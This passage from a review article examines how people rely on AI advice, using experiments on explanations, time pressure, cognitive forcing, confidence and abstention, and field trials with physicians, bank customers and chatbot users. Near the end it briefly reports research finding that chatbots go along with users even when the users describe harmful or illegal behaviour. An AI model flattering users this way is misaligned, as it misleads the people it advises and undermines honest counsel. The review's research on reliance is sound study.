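Over-reliance was impossible in the first two experiments, because the advice was always correct. In the third, half of the estimates people received were double the true number. People gave these less weight than the correct ones, by about 0.11 when the advice was labelled as coming from a crowd and 0.14 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The published coefficients suggest that on hard photographs people gave doubled estimates about as much weight as correct ones, although the researchers don't state the direction of this effect. That would make sense, because a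 doubled estimate is easier to notice for a group of 20 people than for a crowd of 2,000.

Cao and Huang found no significant difference in agreement between easy and hard puzzles. But their agreement rate was a poor test, and participants tended to report relying more on the AI for hard puzzles. In the maze experiments, people without explanations accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Overall, the evidence favours an effect of difficulty.

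Harder tasks probably increase reliance on AI by lowering people's confidence in their own answers. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those with the highest confidence 36% of the time. Switching when unsure is sensible because unsure people are more often wrong, but someone who has no idea of the answer also has little to check the advice against.

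### Time pressure

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that the effect of time pressure on people's reliance on AI depends on which part of the decision is rushed. The researchers gave people spatial puzzles and counting tasks, and separately varied the time they had to reach a first answer and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion before giving a final one.

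People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of the time limit on their first answer varied with the task, and people generally kept that answer. A likely reason is that keeping an answer takes no time, while adopting a different one requires reading and considering it. The extra time may have led people to accept more correct suggestions, so following the AI more often isn't in itself over-reliance.

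The pattern is different when people can use an AI before they have formed a view. Jiayin Zhi and colleagues studied this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026). Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents, a task that took about 20 minutes in pilot tests. Some could use a language model throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

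People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but tended to write worse ones when they had 30. Claire Fu calls this a full reversal in an article for the university's computer science department, but the researchers call the 30-minute result only a trend.

How people used the extra time may explain the result. Those who began alone came up with many more arguments that didn't overlap with the model's, while those who began with the model added very few and went back to the source documents less often. The essays had no single right answer, so this isn't strictly over-reliance, but it suggests that early access to the model can stop people from thinking further even when they have time. With 30 minutes, people who received the model at the end showed less myside bias, a tendency to favour one's own position, than people who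 never had the model.

Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second limit did not make people consult a chatbot more. Two other studies found no single effect of pressure. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were useful (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). Haduong and Smith (2024) combined time limits and payment with different explanations, and found that some combinations improved people's use of advice while others worsened it (*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*).

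### Answering or waiting first

A ready answer may discourage thinking, so *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions" meant to make people think before they see an AI's suggestion. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another group worked without an AI.

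The experiment's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with a similar flavour and less carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap, and the researchers made it pick the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
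|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people working alone still chose the right ingredient almost twice as often as people in the forcing groups.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some right advice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy for the questions where the AI was right, but the averages allow an estimate. If a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, people who saw the suggestion at once were right on about 72% of the other questions, and people in the forcing groups on about 67%. Forcing would then have reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 16 percentage points and right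 advice by about 5. People therefore became better at telling right advice from wrong. But right advice was three times as common, so following it less often cancelled most of the gain from rejecting wrong advice.

The benefit was also smaller when the researchers counted both choices, the ingredient and its replacement. People in the forcing groups followed the AI's wrong swap 26% of the time and the others 30%, a difference that chance could explain.

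Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least. The group averages support this only modestly. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but differences in trust, preference and difficulty were not significant. Comparing individuals gives better evidence, because those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design from satisfaction surveys might therefore leave users more exposed to the AI's errors.

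The researchers also asked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. On the whole task, only they gained significantly when the AI was wrong. On the choice of ingredient, the two groups gained about equally, by 21 and 17 points. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, participants looked for the shortest path through a network in one study and corrected spelling and grammar in another. They relied less on the AI's wrong suggestions when they were given only part of the explanation and had to work out the rest.

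In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of forcing people to write their own answer before seeing a language model's draft. Thirty-four people answered questions about workplace policies using reference documents and the model's drafts. Forcing improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from drafts that contained invented information. Users often wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text, even when the two conflicted. Someone picking from a list has to choose between their first answer and the model's when they differ, but someone writing text can keep both.

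Answering before seeing the AI's advice may not help people judge it. In the arrest predictions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first were slightly worse at telling which advice to accept.

### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiments became a standard reference for the finding that explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, although researchers had hoped they would help people catch its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that people may treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of checking its content, and so trust the AI more whether it is right or wrong.

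Cohen and colleagues tested explanations with newer systems and found that the best kind of help depended on the task. In the visual puzzles described above, the students' accuracy was 37.0% when they first answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation. The explanation did not improve accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

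In a second study, 100 students did visual puzzles in five groups. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with an AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of these four groups saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2025), a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option. The four groups' scores did not differ significantly. Students who read Claude's explanations solved only 16% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, the lowest share of any group with an AI.

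The third study used verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose ten questions, six of which the model had answered correctly, and assigned 20 students to each kind of help.

| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
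| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's own explanation used more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. Such an improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones is rare in this literature. The students also scored above the AI's 60%. This may be synergy, but no group answered the verbal questions without the AI, so the experiment can't confirm it.

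The result needs repeating with more people. The researchers report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, which suggests that one is a copying mistake. The raw difference in recovery is 38 of 80 answers against 22 of 80. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

The results may differ between the tasks because readers can check a verbal argument line by line against a verbal question, but have to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The quality of the explanations may matter too. In the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, and the researchers then had to supply the numbers in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which factor made the difference, because the studies differed in task, model and explanations.

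The maze and used-car experiments also suggest that explanations help more when people can check them. People caught more of the AI's errors when they could see a highlighted path cross a wall, but not when they were given a market price, which a buyer can't verify from the listing. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI and lists three methods that reduce over-reliance: explanations that focus on verification, critiques that the AI writes of its own answers, and uncertainty expressed in the first person, such as "I'm not sure".

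### Stated confidence

Many systems show a confidence level with each answer so that people can be more careful when it is low. This works only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. On the verbal logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than students who saw only the answer. In the visual puzzles, the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, and were often spread over several options. Students who saw them corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, more than any other group, though the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

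An AI's stated confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from age, occupation and similar facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 more alone, and gave their confidence each time. The AI was a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. It was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence, 80.4%, closely matched that accuracy. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time.

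Participants' confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's confidence during the second stage and stayed closer in the third, when the AI was no longer present. The effect appeared even among people who only watched the AI make the decisions, and it was weaker among people who learned the right answer after each prediction. No group made all 120 predictions without an AI, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the task.

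Of the 270 people, 201 were less confident than the AI but already more confident than their accuracy justified, so moving towards 80% made them more overconfident. In the first stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. In the later stages this link was no longer detectable.

Among the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy rejected correct advice more often but followed wrong advice less often. Li and colleagues attribute both to higher self-confidence, which makes people stick to their own answers. A confident AI may therefore lead people to rely on it less, if it makes them more confident in their own answers.

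Still, these 90 people relied on the AI heavily. They initially disagreed with it in at most about 31% of cases, and they switched to its answer in at least 62% of those. This shows people following an AI over their own first judgement more clearly than Cao and Huang's experiment does. Switching was also mostly sensible. If a person who is right 64% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time make unrelated errors, the AI is right in about 69% of their disagreements.

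Using an AI can make people more confident even when the AI does not state how confident it is. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports two studies in which people planned events such as a team retreat or a camping trip. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without advice from a language model. Those who received advice became more confident in the AI and in themselves. In the first study, the researchers removed one important step from each of GPT-4's plans. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check them thoroughly and missed key information. A long, fluent plan may look complete, which would make a missing step harder to notice than a wrong one.

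### AI that sometimes declines to advise

An AI system that withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, but this may also change how they treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered, saw advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and could then change their answer.

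Before the last two decisions, one group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financial experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
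| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The researchers found that abstention, where the AI sometimes declined to give advice, made a significant difference to self-rated experts by preventing a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answers were wrong. Experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes declined went from 61% to 67%. The drop among everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance.

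Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Experts whose AI sometimes declined to give advice did report less mental burden. But their analysis attributes only about 2 points of the 15-percentage-point increase in acceptance to this, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

The advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether abstention affects over-reliance. If people trust an AI's answers more because it could have abstained, they might also accept more of the wrong answers it still gives.

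### The person

Without abstention, people who rated themselves as experts accepted advice about half as often as everyone else. Wolczynski and colleagues review earlier work that found the same pattern: experts tend to reject even good advice, while novices tend to accept even bad advice. Belief in one's expertise may matter more than the expertise. Participants' self-ratings predicted how they responded to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. In the crowd-counting study, too, more accurate participants relied on the algorithm about as much as less accurate ones.

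In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied how people usually make decisions. They asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could choose to see an answer ChatGPT had produced in 2023, and then an explanation. Four of the ten answers were wrong, mostly because the researchers had reversed them.

People who tend to leave decisions to others, a habit psychologists call buckpassing, looked at the AI's answer more often and spent less time on its explanations. People who usually gather information carefully spent more time on the explanations. The differences were small. People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's answer on 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. Decision-making style explained less than 1% of the variation in whether people looked, and accuracy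 did not differ significantly between styles.

Whether people looked was a much better guide to their mistakes.

| Accuracy | Looked at the AI's answer | Did not look |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 57% |

With only two possible answers, 23% accuracy means that people followed wrong answers 77% of the time. They followed right answers only slightly more often, 90% of the time. The 34-point gap overstates the harm, because participants chose when to look, probably when they were unsure, and some would have been wrong anyway.

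Attitudes to AI may also affect over-reliance. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 40 photographs of real faces and 40 AI-generated faces. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from people or from an AI, that was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Among participants who received "AI" guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Among those who received "human" guidance, trust in other people made no difference to accuracy.

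Pearson and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their suggestion that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, because the two groups' results involve different questionnaires, one on attitudes to AI and one on trust in people. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about AI enthusiasts might explain their lower scores. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more followed more of a chatbot's wrong answers.

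### Better discrimination or less reliance

Among the interventions above, explanations that people can check have the best evidence of helping them tell right AI advice from wrong. They worked in mazes and on verbal logic questions, where the material needed to test the AI's answer was on the screen. Making people think first probably also helps somewhat, but it leads them to reject some right advice.

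Other changes mainly raise or lower reliance on right and wrong advice alike. Explanations that people can't check tend to raise it, and greater self-confidence lowers it. As AI systems improve, lowering reliance on all advice becomes less likely to improve decisions.

| Condition | Effect on reliance | Effect on telling right advice from wrong | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Higher, for human advice too | Probably worse | Fairly strong for reliance, weaker for discrimination |
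| Less time to weigh the advice | Lower | Unknown | Weak |
| AI available from the start | People add fewer ideas of their own, even with ample time | Unknown | Weak |
| Answering or waiting first | Lower for wrong advice, slightly lower for right advice | Probably better | Moderate, with mixed later results |
| Explanations people can check | Higher for right advice in verbal logic, lower for wrong advice | Better | Moderate, mostly from small groups |
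| Explanations people can't easily check | Often higher | Little or no improvement | Moderate |
| AI states high confidence | People's self-confidence moves towards the AI's, which may lower reliance | Worse if the AI is also confident when wrong | Moderate for self-confidence, weak for reliance |
| AI sometimes declines to advise | Higher among self-rated experts | Not tested | Weak, from one experiment with advice that was always right |
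| High opinion of one's own expertise | Lower | Unclear | Moderate, from correlations |
| Habit of leaving decisions to others | Slightly higher | No clear effect | Weak, from correlations |
| Positive attitude to AI | Probably higher | Worse when the guidance was worthless | Weak, from correlations |

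## Reliance in medicine, finance and everyday advice

Most participants in the experiments on explanations, time limits and forced first answers were novices with little at stake. Doctors are trained and are responsible for patients, investors can lose money, and someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee can keep questioning it until the answer makes sense. These differences might make people more or less careful with AI advice than the participants were.

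### Doctors and written cases

Early trials suggest that doctors made too little use of AI. In 2024 Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Some of them could use GPT-4, while the others had only their usual reference works. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and chance could explain the difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, 16 points more than the physicians who didn't have it.

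The comparison may make the model look better than it is, because the scoring rewarded complete reasoning. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model can list every textbook test, while doctors have to ration tests and time. Working alone, the nine primary-care physicians in that study followed guidelines 50.5% of the time, and their lapses were mostly omissions. After reviewing an AI's suggestions, they followed guidelines 70.0% of the time, and they often accepted only some of the suggestions.

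Martin (2026) reanalysed readings by 68 radiologists from an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which an AI's predictions did not improve accuracy on average. Radiologists with lower ability gained more from the AI, as did those whose beliefs about their own accuracy were closer to the truth.

Physicians gained more from AI in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians scored higher on patient-care tasks with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped physicians whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

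Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a judge-advisor design in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

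The physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with CORA. Based on the published counts, CORA alone was right on about 87.5%, so physicians using CORA did better than physicians alone (augmentation) but worse than CORA alone (no synergy).

| First answers | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
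| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians corrected 64% of their mistakes when CORA was right, and gave up 35% of their right answers when it was wrong. They were much better at telling good advice from bad than the people who judged hotel reviews. The paper's title stresses false reliance, but following wrong advice cost these physicians 17 right answers, while rejecting right advice cost them 61. (The six answers lost in the first row are odd, since CORA had agreed with them, and may be slips.)

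Citations made the physicians more willing to switch to CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77% of its corrections, but they also gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. When they saw no support, they accepted only 34% of its corrections and gave up a right answer in 2 of 25 cases. The physicians themselves rated the sources, so some may have rated them generously because CORA had already persuaded them.

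Physicians were usually right to believe a citation. When CORA and a physician disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support for its answer, and in 50 of the 75 where the physician saw none. Physicians rejected two-thirds of those 50 correct answers.

CORA and the physicians were both wrong on 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were unrelated. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit that health systems could use to measure this overlap between a clinician's errors and a model's.

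### Errors planted in the advice

Two trials tested what doctors do when a chatbot's advice contains deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could optionally consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

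Physicians offered flawed ChatGPT recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

No group worked without the AI, so the gap may partly reflect physicians being misled by errors, but it also reflects that those who ignored the flawed advice lacked the correct advice the other group received. Physicians given flawed advice named the correct leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, physicians given flawed advice still got about 62% of the flawed cases right, which gives a rough idea of how often physicians resisted the errors.

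Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This supports the view that people defer too readily, although the ten correct suggestions also gave the radiologists a reason to expect more.

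A later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and a coloured rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings indicated which cases to doubt, so they may have helped as much by supplying evidence as by encouraging caution. The result fits the view that people's reliance on an AI depends on what they know about its accuracy.

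### Patients in real clinics

Mistakes in these trials could not hurt a patient, but Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read their notes in the background. When it detects a serious problem, it shows a red alert that the clinician must read but may disregard.

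Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. The tool also prompts clinicians to document more, so some of that improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

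An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff found many cases in which clinicians had ignored feedback that was correct and useful. Under the new version, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. The evidence from Nairobi fits the second view best, since the main obstacle was that clinicians did not use the advice. But following the tool could still have caused some new errors, even though the total number fell.

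*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. To look for deference, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, and they conclude that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. However, the test could miss some deference, because a few wrong diagnoses copied from a chatbot would hardly change the general character of thousands of notes.

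### Members of the public with symptoms

Patients may use a chatbot before they see a doctor. In a 2025 trial led from the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some could talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

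| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out important details, or left a condition the chatbot had named out of their final answer. People who simply repeated a good answer would have scored far higher, so the result doesn't show deference to the chatbot. It doesn't clearly show stubbornness either, since people can't reject the right advice until they have got it out of the chatbot and recognised it. Experiments that print one suggestion beside each question skip that step, so they probably overstate how much a good model helps people who know little about the subject.

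### Bank customers and a banker who has AI

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues compared an AI with financial advisers who used it. Working with a large German savings bank in 2021, they trained a neural network on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right on 73% of loans outside its training data. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about as accurate as the AI.

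The researchers showed this advice to 130 customers in two branches. Each customer had €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, then saw the advice and decided again. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. They told a third group only about the banker, although the AI had also helped.

For four of the loans, the AI and the banker with AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI and 79.2% when it came from the banker with AI. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew that the banker had used AI. Having a person involved seems to have made the difference. In a follow-up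 experiment with 100 people online, the researchers traced the effect to emotional trust rather than to a belief that the advice was better.

These customers gave an AI less weight than a human adviser, the opposite of what Klingbeil and colleagues and Logg and colleagues found in the laboratory. But the figures are agreement rates, so they are weaker evidence about whether customers set aside their own judgement.

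Following the advice earned customers more money. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher for customers with the banker's version, mostly because of riskier loans. That fits the view that people give good AI advice too little weight. However, every customer saw the same ten loans and the recommendations were right on seven, so a few different defaults could have changed the result. Customers were also investing money the researchers gave them, and only a small share, chosen by lottery, received the proceeds.

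The experiment also raises a problem for the common safeguard of having a person check an AI's output. The bankers did not make the recommendations more accurate, but their involvement made customers more likely to follow them. Yang and colleagues point out the risk that, with a poor AI, the same reassurance would increase customers' losses.

### Acting on a chatbot's personal advice

Most questions people ask a chatbot about their own lives have no known correct answer, so researchers have to measure what people do after getting advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They had 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group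 discussed hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Participants followed advice that would be costly or hard to reverse about as often as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes.

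The researchers found no lasting benefit from the advice. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People who said they had followed advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Someone ready to make a change may be more likely both to act and to feel better.

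This trial is the strongest evidence that people act on what chatbots tell them. It gives less support to the view that people defer too readily, although it is often read that way, because the researchers did not ask participants beforehand what they planned to do. Someone who already planned to see a doctor about a cough and got the same advice from GPT-4o counts as having followed it. The trial also had no human advisers for comparison, and following the advice was rarely dangerous, because only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful and a filter removed those. People were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests that it sometimes changed their plans. All of this relies on participants' own reports.

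A chatbot had no average effect in Cheung's donation experiment, where the researchers observed a decision about real money and used the much newer ChatGPT-5.5. People also seem to notice how well a chatbot argues. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which makes all these figures harder to interpret. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research in *Science* which found that chatbots tended to go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. Someone who follows a chatbot that has repeated their own opinion is also following their own judgement, and may become more stubborn as a result, but a survey would still record them as relying on AI.

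Records of real conversations also don't show what people would have decided alone. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher on topics such as relationships. The logs contain people's questions and Claude's replies, but seldom what people did afterwards.

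### What changes outside the laboratory

Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors often never learn how a diagnosis turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment performed. Doctors and advisers therefore have little chance to learn when an AI fails, unlike the people who sorted noisy images.

Repeated use can raise or lower reliance. The ten correct mammogram suggestions may have raised it. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's results in their final judgements because they found checking them too burdensome. A half-hour experiment can miss both effects.

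People outside the laboratory also choose when to ask for advice, and they probably ask most when they are unsure. A study that counts only the questions people put to a chatbot should therefore find them following a larger share of its wrong answers than one that shows everyone advice on every decision. It would miss the decisions in which people trusted themselves and didn't open the chatbot.

Professionals can over-rely on AI even though they have to answer for their decisions, which research on automation suggests should make them more careful. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The researchers also had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and over-reliance accounted for a steady share of the incidents reported from 2015 to 2025. Incident reports can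 show that over-reliance happens in practice, but not how often, because nobody reports the cases where a lawyer checked the citations.

### Field data that would settle the question

A better field study would record a professional's provisional judgement before the AI's advice appears, and would randomly withhold the advice in some cases. Researchers would also need to establish the right answer independently, for example from a biopsy or from whether a borrower repaid. One group would skip the provisional judgement, in case making it changes how people use the advice.

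Such a study could use the AI's own errors instead of planting them, but it would have to be large. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the clinician's first answer is right in half of those, only 25 cases in 1,000 would show whether clinicians give up a right answer for a wrong one. To estimate how often they do, to within about 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 400 such cases, or 16,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses. The Nairobi study covered more than twice as many visits, but many primary care patients recover without a confirmed diagnosis.

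For personal advice, researchers could ask people, before they open the chatbot, what they intend to do. They could also assign some people to a human adviser instead, and check what people did using appointments or bank records rather than their memory. Repeating the measurements after six months would show whether regular use had changed the results.

The three views predict different results. If people defer too readily, they should give up right answers almost as often as they correct wrong ones, and they should do so more often as the months pass. If they rely too much on their own judgement, they should reject most of the AI's corrections even in areas where its record is much better than theirs. If reliance depends on the AI's accuracy and the effort of checking it, people should switch to the AI's answer more often on the kinds of case where it has done well, and should catch more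 of its mistakes when checking takes a minute than when it takes an hour.
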